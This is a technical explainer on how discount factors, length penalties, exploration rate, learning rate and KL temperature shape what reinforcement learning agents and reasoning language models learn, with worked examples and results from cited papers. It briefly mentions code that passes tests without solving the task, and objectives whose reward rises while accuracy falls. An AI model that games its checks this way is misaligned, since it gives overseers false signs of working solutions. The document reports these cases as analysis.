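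- With γ = 0.9, the coin flip counts for only ±0.05, so the agent always chooses correctly.

With 1,000 trials of each action, the agent with γ = 0.99 would almost never make this mistake. If the action did influence the coin, an agent with γ = 0.9 could miss the effect however much data it had. The best γ therefore depends on both the task and the amount of data.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) studies this trade-off by separating two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor is a fixed part of how the designer scores a finished policy. The algorithm uses the training discount factor, which the paper calls the guidance discount factor, to find a policy. In Dota 2, a win counts the same whenever it comes, so the evaluation discount factor is 1, while OpenAI's training discount factor was always below 1.

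In the setting Jiang and colleagues study, the agent estimates the environment's transition probabilities from data and then computes the best policy for that estimate. A low training γ limits which policies this procedure can select. At γ = 0 the agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so if there are no ties, only one policy is possible whatever the data. As γ rises, more policies are optimal for some set of transition probabilities. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and Jiang and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, at least 256 of them are possible once γ is high enough. When many policies are possible and there is little data, the procedure may select one because of chance features of the data. Statisticians call this overfitting, and they call methods that limit it regularisation.

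Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound on the resulting loss. Write h for the effective horizon at the training γ, h_eval for the one at the evaluation γ, R for the largest possible reward, and n for the number of samples of each action in each state. With high probability, if the rewards are known and never negative, the loss in any state is at most

R(h_eval − h) + 2Rh²·√(L/2n),

where L is a logarithm that grows with the number of policies that can come out as optimal. The first term is the cost of being short-sighted, and it falls as h grows. The second is the cost of errors in the estimated probabilities, and it rises with h but shrinks with more data. If L stays fixed, the value of h that minimises the bound is proportional to √n, so doubling the horizon takes four times as much data. The bound is too loose to give a usable γ, though. For an evaluation γ of 0.99 and a training γ of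 0.9, the first term alone is 90R, while no policy can earn more than 100R.

In their experiments, they generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, set the evaluation γ to 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions to learn from. The best training γ rose with the amount of data but on average stayed below about 0.65. This low value probably reflects the random problems more than any general property of γ. The next state in these problems depends largely on chance, so the effects of an action fade quickly and ignoring the distant future does little harm. In the two-loop problem, by contrast, a γ of 0.65 gives the wrong answer even with perfect knowledge of the environment.

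Temporal-difference methods update each value estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several of these methods, lowering γ is equivalent to leaving it unchanged and adding a regularisation penalty to the quantity the algorithm minimises. The benefit depends strongly on the size and distribution of the data. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) concludes that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't see the whole state. Dota 2 is such a case, since each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings.

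### Two discount factors in one algorithm

OpenAI Five learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates future return, which the algorithm uses to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count in the critic's estimate. It can also shrink the actor's updates from later steps, by multiplying the update from step t by γ^t.

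Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, point out that the theory requires the same γ in the actor and the critic, but practitioners usually discount only in the critic. They ran PPO 30 times per configuration on six simulated robot tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, and scored agents by undiscounted return. The theoretically correct critic for this score has γ = 1, but in every task one of the lower values they tried, from 0.95 to 0.995, did better.

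Shorter horizons help partly because they reduce noise, but Zhang and colleagues found that they also seem to help because the network can learn simpler internal features for them. The researchers replaced the discounted critic with one that adds up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. An intermediate horizon usually worked best when the network had to learn only the horizons up to the one in use. But when it had to learn all horizons up to 1,024 steps, whichever one was in use, the longest was almost always among the best.

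Zhang and colleagues also tested agents scored on the discounted return, using two robots and six values of γ for each. The usual version of PPO, without discounting in the actor, did better than the theoretically correct version in 8 of the 12 cases. They then reversed the sign of all rewards late in each run, when rewards hardly affected the score (after about 300 steps for γ = 0.99). With this change, the theoretically correct version did much better in 10 of the 12 cases. Training on late steps at full weight is useful when they resemble the early ones, but it can seriously harm performance when they don't.

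### Win rate as a separate measure

OpenAI could train on a discounted sum of invented rewards because it measured winning separately. During training, a dedicated group of computers ran matches between the latest agent and a pool of reference agents, and updated the latest agent's TrueSkill rating about every two hours. When progress levelled off, the team changed settings such as γ, team spirit and the learning rate, keeping some changes and reversing others. Matches against humans were a further check, since most of the reference agents came from OpenAI Five's own training history.

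A designer couldn't have used the training return to compare values of γ, because the return itself depends on γ. An agent that earns 1 per step has a discounted return of 500 at γ = 0.998 and about 3,333 at γ = 0.9997, although it plays no better. The comparison requires a score calculated without γ.

The training return could also fail to reflect improvements in play. While looking into a failed update, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because the reward stayed about the same.

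A separate measure helps less if nobody uses it to choose the setting in question. OpenAI never searched systematically for better reward weights, and its initial choice worked fairly well. At one stage the agents got into the habit of moving as a group of five, which brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term. The team added a penalty for leaving an assigned area, though a later test suggested that the penalty may have been unnecessary.

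Dota 2 is also an unusually favourable case because every game has a clear winner and OpenAI could play thousands of games without harming anyone. A designer whose goal takes years to assess, or who can't risk failed attempts, has no comparable score for choosing γ.

### Choosing γ automatically

OpenAI adjusted γ by hand. Jiang and colleagues had already tested an automatic method, cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, computed policies for several training values of γ on two parts, and scored them on the third with the evaluation γ. They repeated this with each part held out and kept the γ with the best average score. No fixed γ was best for all amounts of data, but cross-validation came close to the best one for each amount.

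Other researchers have let the horizon vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) proposes planning fewer steps ahead in states where the agent's model of the environment is less accurate. In *AdaGamma* (2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose a γ between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state.

The obvious way to train such a network is to adjust γ until the agent's value estimates agree better with one another, but this can reduce the disagreement without the agent learning anything useful, because a lower γ gives later estimates less influence. Wang and colleagues observed this with two methods. In one, γ became almost the same in every state. The other checked the errors on held-out data, and γ still fell to an average of 0.9, the lowest value allowed. Holding out data worked for Jiang and colleagues because they scored policies by the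 evaluation objective, whereas Wang and colleagues' second method scored the agreement between estimates.

AdaGamma instead compares a one-step estimate that uses the learned γ with a return over several steps that uses a separate reference γ, so lowering the learned γ no longer automatically reduces the error. On a simulated humanoid robot, soft actor-critic scored 6,908 with AdaGamma and 5,371 with a fixed γ. Another adaptive method reached 6,606, so most of the gain didn't depend on AdaGamma's design. On a navigation task, the improvement for soft actor-critic was smaller than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese retailer JD.com, also report statistically significant gains in a four-week test on the company's logistics platform.

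The designer still has to tune AdaGamma by choosing the allowed range for γ, a target value, the number of steps in the comparison and the weights of three penalties. AdaGamma learns γ from how closely two estimates of return agree, and neither estimate measures the intended goal.

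## Reasoning language models: how discounting and length penalties change answers

A reasoning language model writes out its working before its final answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The attempt ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. A checking program then gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. In mathematics the checker compares the answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs tests, which code can sometimes pass without solving the task.

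A correct answer earns a reward of 1 at its last token and nothing before then, so a correct answer of T tokens has a return of γ^(T−1). With γ = 1, this return is 1 at any length, and the expected return is the model's accuracy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models use γ = 1. The return stays finite without discounting because every answer ends. With γ = 1, length affects the objective only through the token limit, because a correct solution too long to fit earns nothing.

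With γ below 1, the reward for a correct answer shrinks with every token the model writes, while a wrong answer earns 0 at any length.

### A short attempt against a long one

Suppose a model can attempt a hard problem in two ways. A 1,000-token attempt is right 30% of the time, and a 4,000-token attempt is right 90% of the time.

| γ | Return of the 1,000-token attempt | Return of the 4,000-token attempt | Optimal |
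|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | long |
| 0.9999 | 0.27 | 0.60 | long |
| 0.9995 | 0.18 | 0.12 | short |
| 0.999 | 0.11 | 0.02 | short |

The two returns are equal when γ^3000 = 1/3, or γ ≈ 0.99963. An engineer could easily treat 0.9999 and 0.9995 as the same setting, but a model that learned perfectly at γ = 0.9995 would get 30% of such problems right when it could get 90%.

At γ = 0.99, a common value for simulated robots, discounting removes almost all of the reward for even the short, 1,000-token attempt. A ten-token guess that is right once in a hundred tries has an expected return of 0.009, about 700 times that of the 1,000-token attempt.

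The threshold also depends on how much the extra tokens improve accuracy. If the short attempt were right 89% of the time, the long one would have the higher return only above γ = 0.9999963. If both were equally accurate, the short one would have the higher return at every γ below 1.

### Correctness first, brevity second

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses discounting to break such ties. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The paper proves that if the checker gives only 0 or 1 and answers have a maximum length, every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average.

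The proof uses an approximation. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct answers, then for γ close to 1

return ≈ p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

As γ approaches 1, the term with L becomes too small to outweigh any difference in p, so it affects the ranking only among policies with the same p.

The theorem doesn't cover every γ below 1, because at lower values the term with L can outweigh a real difference in accuracy. In the example, the more accurate attempt gets the higher return only when γ is above 0.99963, or above 0.9999963 if the accuracy gap is one percentage point. The approximation also fails when γ is further from 1. For the 4,000-token attempt at γ = 0.9995, it gives a return of −0.9 instead of the true 0.12.

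Ayoub and colleagues note that some γ below 1 is high enough for every question in a finite set. But their upper bound on how high γ must be is far too close to 1 to be useful, because a language model has a state for every possible sequence of tokens up to the length limit. A new question may also need a higher γ than any question in training.

They therefore chose γ by experiment. They first tuned the other settings without discounting, then looked for the γ that gave the shortest answers while keeping accuracy on the training questions at least as high as with γ = 1. Accuracy served as a score that doesn't depend on γ, as win rate did in Dota 2.

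They trained four models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. They trained the smaller models on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. They trained the larger models on another collection of maths problems and tested them on four other benchmarks, including the AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 competitions.

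| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
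| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

On GSM8K and MATH, answers became 13% to 22% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. These results are averages over three training runs and ten evaluation runs, so they are fairly reliable. The larger models' accuracy gains are less certain. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so over five evaluation runs the improvement from 14.0% to 19.3% is 8 more correct answers out of 150. The theorem doesn't explain a gain either, because no discounted policy can be more accurate than the best undiscounted one. If the gain is real, training with γ = 1 must have failed to reach that best policy.

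In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, Ayoub and colleagues varied γ on GSM8K. Lower values reliably gave shorter answers, but accuracy could fall.

The choice of tokens to discount also matters. Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reasoning, not the final answer. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

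Discounting works particularly well where a shorter attempt is also a better one. *GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments for language models, includes a game in which the model guesses a hidden number between 1 and 50 and is told after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. Given enough turns, a model can win every game by guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on, and with γ = 1 this earns as much reward as a faster strategy. With lower values of γ, a small Qwen model learned binary search, which halves the range with each guess and needs at most six guesses.

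### Penalties for long answers

Many designers keep γ at 1 and subtract a penalty for length instead. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens get no length penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where the system cuts the answer off.

This penalty doesn't affect the choice between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, but it can change which of two longer attempts is optimal. Suppose a 15,000-token attempt is right half the time and a 19,000-token attempt is right 70% of the time. The shorter one has an expected reward of 0. The longer one has an expected reward of 0.4 for correctness minus 0.64 for length, or −0.24, so the shorter, less accurate attempt is optimal.

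The developers started with a harsher rule that gave every truncated answer a punitive reward. They warn that this can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36% when they excluded truncated answers from training, and later from 38% to 41% when they added the gradual penalty. A length penalty can therefore improve accuracy, at least when it replaces an abrupt cut-off and applies only to very long answers.

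A penalty on every token is riskier. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small Llama model received 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 for every token, whether or not the answer was correct. Under this rule, a correct answer of more than 201 tokens earns less than a one-token wrong answer. The table below shows the results on GSM8K, where the last column is accuracy minus 0.005 times average length.

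| Training steps | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

Training raised the average reward, which was the specified objective, by about 40%, while accuracy fell by a third. The objective itself caused the loss of accuracy.

Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting. Near γ = 1, the two rank accuracy and brevity in the same order, but they differ on wrong answers. A discount doesn't reduce the reward for a wrong answer, since γ times 0 is 0. A penalty per token makes long wrong answers worse than short ones, so on a problem the model can't solve, the best policy is to give up at once. This saves computing time if the model could never learn to solve the problem. But early in training, a model may fail at problems that it could learn to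 solve, and a penalty per token discourages the long attempts it needs to learn from.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

Length can also affect training when the reward function doesn't mention it. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If a group contains two right and two wrong answers, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then raises the probability of each token in the right answers and lowers it in the wrong ones. Before doing this, the original version of GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens in that answer.

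| Answer | Advantage | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −1 | −0.00025 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | +1 | +0.00025 |

When training divides each answer's update by its length, it pushes down a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens four times as hard per token as a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens, even though both earn a reward of 0. Long wrong answers are therefore more likely to persist. Among right answers, the division favours short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and pointed out that it may partly explain why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, grew steadily longer during training. Many people had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

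The division is part of the learning procedure, not the objective, so it doesn't change the rewards or which policy is most accurate. But the updates no longer follow the direction that would improve accuracy fastest, so training can reach a different policy.

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which drops GRPO's division by length and by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even when the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter, while reasoning performance stayed about the same.

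Liu and colleagues also examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. All five divided the loss by answer length, although the PPO formula doesn't, and some had done so before GRPO existed. They suspect that the practice comes from pretraining, where every text fills a window of the same size, so the division makes no difference.

*DAPO* instead averages over all the tokens in a group, so each token has the same weight however long its answer is. Its developers noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which the original version barely discouraged. The change added only one percentage point on AIME 2024 but made training more stable. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), several later methods also leave out the division by length.

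Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the effect of discounting. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, and two of them take 1,000 tokens and the other two 1,100. With γ = 1, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. With γ = 0.9999, the rewards are 0.905 and 0.896. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into advantages of +1 for the shorter answers and −1 for the longer ones, as large as those between right and wrong answers in the table above. Without the division, the advantages would be about +0.0045 and −0.0045. Moving γ closer to 1 barely weakens the push toward shorter answers. In the objective, a γ close to 1 makes brevity only a tie-breaker, but on easy questions standard GRPO can weight it as heavily as correctness.

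Answer length can drift in either direction. In the audio-reasoning experiments of *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shortened the answers until almost no reasoning was left. The paper's own reward also scored the quality of the reasoning, and without a length penalty it made the answers grow until training became unstable.

### How much accuracy shorter answers cost

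Several studies from 2026 measure how length control affects accuracy. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in several ways and tested it on seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 8,809 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 69.5% | 5,689 |
| GRPO, penalty relative to the group's other answers | 60.3% | 2,993 |
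| GRPO, penalty based on a fixed length | 66.3% | 4,712 |
| GRPO, extra weight on the shortest right answers | 71.3% | 4,716 |

(Four of the seven accuracy scores behind the "GRPO without a penalty" row are identical to those of a larger model in the same table, which may be a copying error.)

The group-relative penalty reduced accuracy most on hard problems. Compared with the untrained model, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 43.8% on AIME 2024, but only from 94.8% to 93.3% on the easier GSM8K. An average over mostly easy questions could have hidden the drop on hard ones.

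The methods in the last two rows produce answers of almost the same length, but their accuracy differs by five percentage points. The method in the last row, which Wang and colleagues propose, gives only the shortest correct answer in each group a small extra increase in probability, so it does not reward wrong answers for being short.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the correlation between length and correctness within each group. At first it was negative, meaning shorter answers were more often right and the model could safely cut some of its text. As training continued with the same penalty, the correlation moved towards zero. Stronger penalties reduced both length and accuracy faster.

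In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with different length penalties and penalty strengths, and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with a penalty scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without one scored 19.5% using over 12,000. The best strength varied between models and methods, so a value from one paper may not suit another model or method.

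Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers to each question and checked whether the most common one was right. As reasoning got longer, the most common answer kept being right on more questions, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or declined. However, individual answers differed from the most common one more often. The best length therefore depends on whether users get a single answer or the most common of many.

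Penalties that distinguish between questions or between steps seem to do better than uniform ones:

- Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, put more weight on learning from hard questions and encourage brevity on easy ones. They report answers up to 77% shorter, with higher accuracy.
- *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a penalty that falls mainly on steps that contribute little to the correct answer. It reduced length by 64.3% on average and improved accuracy by 5.7% relative to the starting model.

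Both results come from the methods' own developers. The baseline in each is the starting model, so some of the accuracy gain may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the penalty.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) suggests why uniform length penalties do badly. In experiments with Qwen3 models, length mattered mainly on questions that the model answered correctly in more than a quarter but no more than three quarters of its attempts. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or much longer. A uniform penalty applies to those questions too, and it pushes the model away from that length.

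Stopping early can also limit the damage. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) describes training that alternates between accuracy phases and compression phases. Compressing for too long harmed the models, so the researchers had to end that phase before the harm occurred. After a further accuracy phase, answers to easy problems stayed short, while answers to difficult problems remained close to the length limit.

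### Brevity as a goal and as a cost

For most maths and programming questions, the intended goal is a correct answer. Shorter reasoning saves time and computing power, but it has no other benefit for a user who never reads it. Ayoub and colleagues' stated aim is more concise reasoning with no loss in accuracy. No fixed γ below 1 expresses that aim for all questions, so they had to check accuracy separately.

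Brevity can also be part of the goal. The number-guessing game, for example, is meant to teach the skill of finding the number in few turns. A user may also ask for a short explanation or need a reply within a few seconds. Yang and colleagues describe a method called LCPO, in which the prompt specifies a length budget and training penalises the model for missing it. The user can then decide how much length matters for each question.

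If the only drawback of using more tokens is their cost, we can use their price to check a setting. At $10 per million tokens, the 4,000-token attempt in the opening example costs 3 cents more than the 1,000-token attempt and is right 60 percentage points more often. The longer attempt is therefore worth the extra money if a correct answer is worth more than 5 cents. But a model trained at γ = 0.9995 has an incentive to choose the shorter one however much a correct answer is worth, even when the question is about the load on a bridge.

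## Cliff walking: exploration rate, learning rate and temperature

Like the discount factor, the exploration rate, ε, can change which behaviour is best. Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, shows how. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the goal in the bottom right corner. The ten cells between these corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. There is no discounting, and the attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal.

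The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. A safer route along the top row takes 17 steps, for a return of −17. If every move goes as intended, the edge route is optimal.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two basic algorithms that keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Both usually explore at random with probability ε, which is known as the ε-greedy rule. After each step, they do the following:

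1. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Compute a target, which is r plus γ times an estimate of the return from s′ onwards.
3. Move Q(s, a) towards the target by a fraction α, the learning rate.

Only the target differs:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

Suppose the agent steps right along the edge and is now six steps from the goal. If the estimates in the new cell are accurate for an agent that makes no further mistakes, they are −6 for right, −8 for up, −8 for left and −113 for down, since a fall gives a reward of −100 and the agent then needs 13 more steps. Q-learning's target is −1 − 6 = −7, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa's target is usually −7 too. But with ε = 0.1, each of the four moves has a 2.5% chance of being picked at random, so on average one time in 40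 the agent steps off the cliff and the target is −114. Sarsa's average target is about −9.8.

As Sarsa keeps updating, the risk of falling from later edge cells lowers the estimated values of earlier ones, until moving away from the edge has a higher estimate than continuing along it. The agent's random moves don't affect Q-learning's estimates, so Q-learning learns the edge route, and the agent sometimes falls off while following it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Sarsa with a fixed ε converges to the values of the ε-greedy policy, not the optimal policy.

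The textbook experiment used ε = 0.1 and ran for 500 attempts. Sarsa's return levelled off at about −25 per attempt and Q-learning's at about −50. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same two routes at ε = 0.3.

### When the safe route is best

With ε = 0.1, the chance of crossing all ten edge cells without a random step down is 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, so the agent has about a 22% chance of falling. The table below gives the average return of the edge route for several values of ε. The calculation includes only downward slips on those ten cells and assumes that the agent retries the same route after a fall.

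| ε | Chance of a fall per crossing | Average return, edge route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −13 |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | −15.7 |
| 0.02 | 4.9% | −18.5 |
| 0.1 | 22% | −43.6 |
| 0.3 | 54% | −138 |

By the same count, the safe route always returns −17, so it is better than the edge route once ε exceeds about 0.015. The measured returns are somewhat lower because other slips lengthen both routes and the agent can also step into the cliff from the starting cell.

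The best route depends on whether the agent will keep exploring. If someone switches exploration off after training, the edge route is best. If the agent has to keep exploring, for instance because its surroundings change, the safe route is better, because the specified objective then in effect includes the agent's random moves. With ε left at 0.1, the edge route scores about 27 points less per attempt than the safe route. Sarsa's safe route scores only 4 points less than the edge route when exploration is off.

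Designers can avoid the conflict by lowering ε gradually. If ε falls to zero slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often, Sarsa also converges to the optimal policy. Designers can also reduce falls during training without giving up the optimal values. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) tested G-learning, a variant of Q-learning with softer updates, on the cliff with ε = 0.1. G-learning avoided the cliff better than Expected Sarsa, which averages over the possible next actions, and converged faster to the correct values.

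Switching off exploration doesn't remove random moves that come from the environment, such as wheels slipping on a wet floor. Both algorithms learn to allow for slips that occur during training, because the slips affect which states follow each action. A robot trained on a simulated dry floor and deployed with ε set to zero may therefore take the edge route on a wet floor, where that route is a bad choice.

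### What the learning rate can change

The learning rate leaves the optimal policy as it was, but it can affect whether the agent finds it. Besides continued exploration, the standard convergence proofs for Q-learning with a table require that the learning rates α₁, α₂, α₃, … used in successive updates of each table entry satisfy

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞.

The condition on the sum keeps the updates large enough in total to correct any initial error. The condition on the squares makes them shrink fast enough for noise to average out. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … satisfy both conditions. Rates of 1, 1/4, 1/9, … shrink too fast, so the estimates can get stuck at wrong values. A constant rate of 0.1 never shrinks, so the estimates can keep fluctuating.

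Many designers use a constant rate anyway, because it lets the agent forget old experiences. An experience that is n updates old has weight α(1 − α)ⁿ in the current estimate. This weight halves about every 7 updates at α = 0.1 and every 69 at α = 0.01. A high rate therefore helps when the environment changes, but it gives single accidents a lot of weight. In the Sarsa example above, one random fall at α = 1 would set the estimate for the preceding step to −114. On the cliff grid, Sarsa with a high constant learning rate does worse over 100,000 attempts than over its first 100, because its estimates diverge.

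The learning rate can also affect which solution the agent settles on. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes a grid with a small reward and a large one, where an agent without exploration could get stuck going to the small one. Some exploration made the agent more likely to find the large one. The simulations used a learning rate of α = 1, because at lower learning rates all the agents explored more and the exploration rate ε made less difference.

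These settings can matter more when several agents learn in the same environment. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, simulated two competing sellers that use Q-learning to set prices from 0 to 6. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, demand falls as the lower price rises, and each seller's reward is its profit. Carissimo and colleagues tried ten values each of α, ε and γ for each seller, giving a million pairings. They ran every pairing 40 times for 40,000 rounds and scored the sellers by average profit, including the rounds in which they explored.

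When α and ε were both close to zero, prices moved towards the competitive level at every γ. Other settings kept prices higher. The pairings on the frontier of the two sellers' possible earnings matched a seller that learned fast, explored often and looked far ahead with one that learned slowly, explored little and was short-sighted. The slow learner earned more. There was only one pairing in which neither designer could gain by changing their own settings. Both sellers in that pairing had α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and γ = 0.22, and their prices fluctuated only slightly above the competitive level.

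Carissimo and colleagues conclude that very high prices require the designers to coordinate their settings. That conclusion depends partly on how they scored the sellers. Earlier studies found stable high prices when they judged only the prices after learning, with exploration fading out. The simulated market is also very simple. The three settings varied together, so the result can't be attributed to the learning rate alone, but the reward function stayed the same throughout. Q-learning's guarantee doesn't apply here, because each seller's environment changes as the other one learns. One seller's learning rate can therefore change which policy is best for the other.

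For language models, the usual problem with a high learning rate is that training collapses. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a run of Qwen-3 8B on competition maths problems with a constant learning rate, in which the reward peaked near step 200 and was close to zero by step 280. Lowering the rate over time avoided this. *GlyphBench* (2026) compared learning rates on the game Snake and found that higher ones could bring quick early gains followed by a collapse. In one case on the easy version, the average return fell from 0.613 to 0.015. A designer who looked only at the early part of such a run could easily choose the wrong rate.

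### How temperature changes the best policy

Temperature, written β, is part of the specified objective. The agent maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is its policy and π₀ is a reference policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the agent gives, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same.

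The best policy has a simple formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by adding a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero:

R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The best policy is therefore

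π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived this form by 2007, and researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

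If one of two possible answers has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, the formula multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Better answer, if 50% under π₀ | Better answer, if 1% under π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At β = 1, even an agent that has learned perfectly will, 27% of the time, give the worse of two answers that were equally likely before training, and more training would not lower that rate.

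Only the ratio R/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. A designer who rescales the rewards therefore also has to rescale β to keep the same objective. Without a temperature, doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, although a learning rate tuned to the old rewards can stop working well.

### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for acting randomly. Entropy is the average of −log π(y). It is zero for a policy that always does the same thing and highest for one that chooses evenly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity that connects the bonus to the KL penalty:

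−KL(π ‖ π₀) = entropy of π + the average of log π₀(y) under π.

If π₀ gives every action the same probability, the last term is a constant. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and the best policy is proportional to exp(R/β). Soft actor-critic, the robot-control algorithm discussed earlier, uses an entropy bonus at every step.

The entropy bonus can make it better for the agent never to reach the goal. Choosing evenly among four moves has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and choosing evenly among three has ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If β = 1 and the agent moves at random but never steps down from the row along the edge, each step brings a reward of −1 and a bonus of at least 1.10. The agent therefore gains at least 0.10 per step, and its total grows without limit if it never reaches the goal. At β = 0.1, the bonus is at most 0.14 per step, which is too small to offset the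 −1, so the agent does better by finishing.

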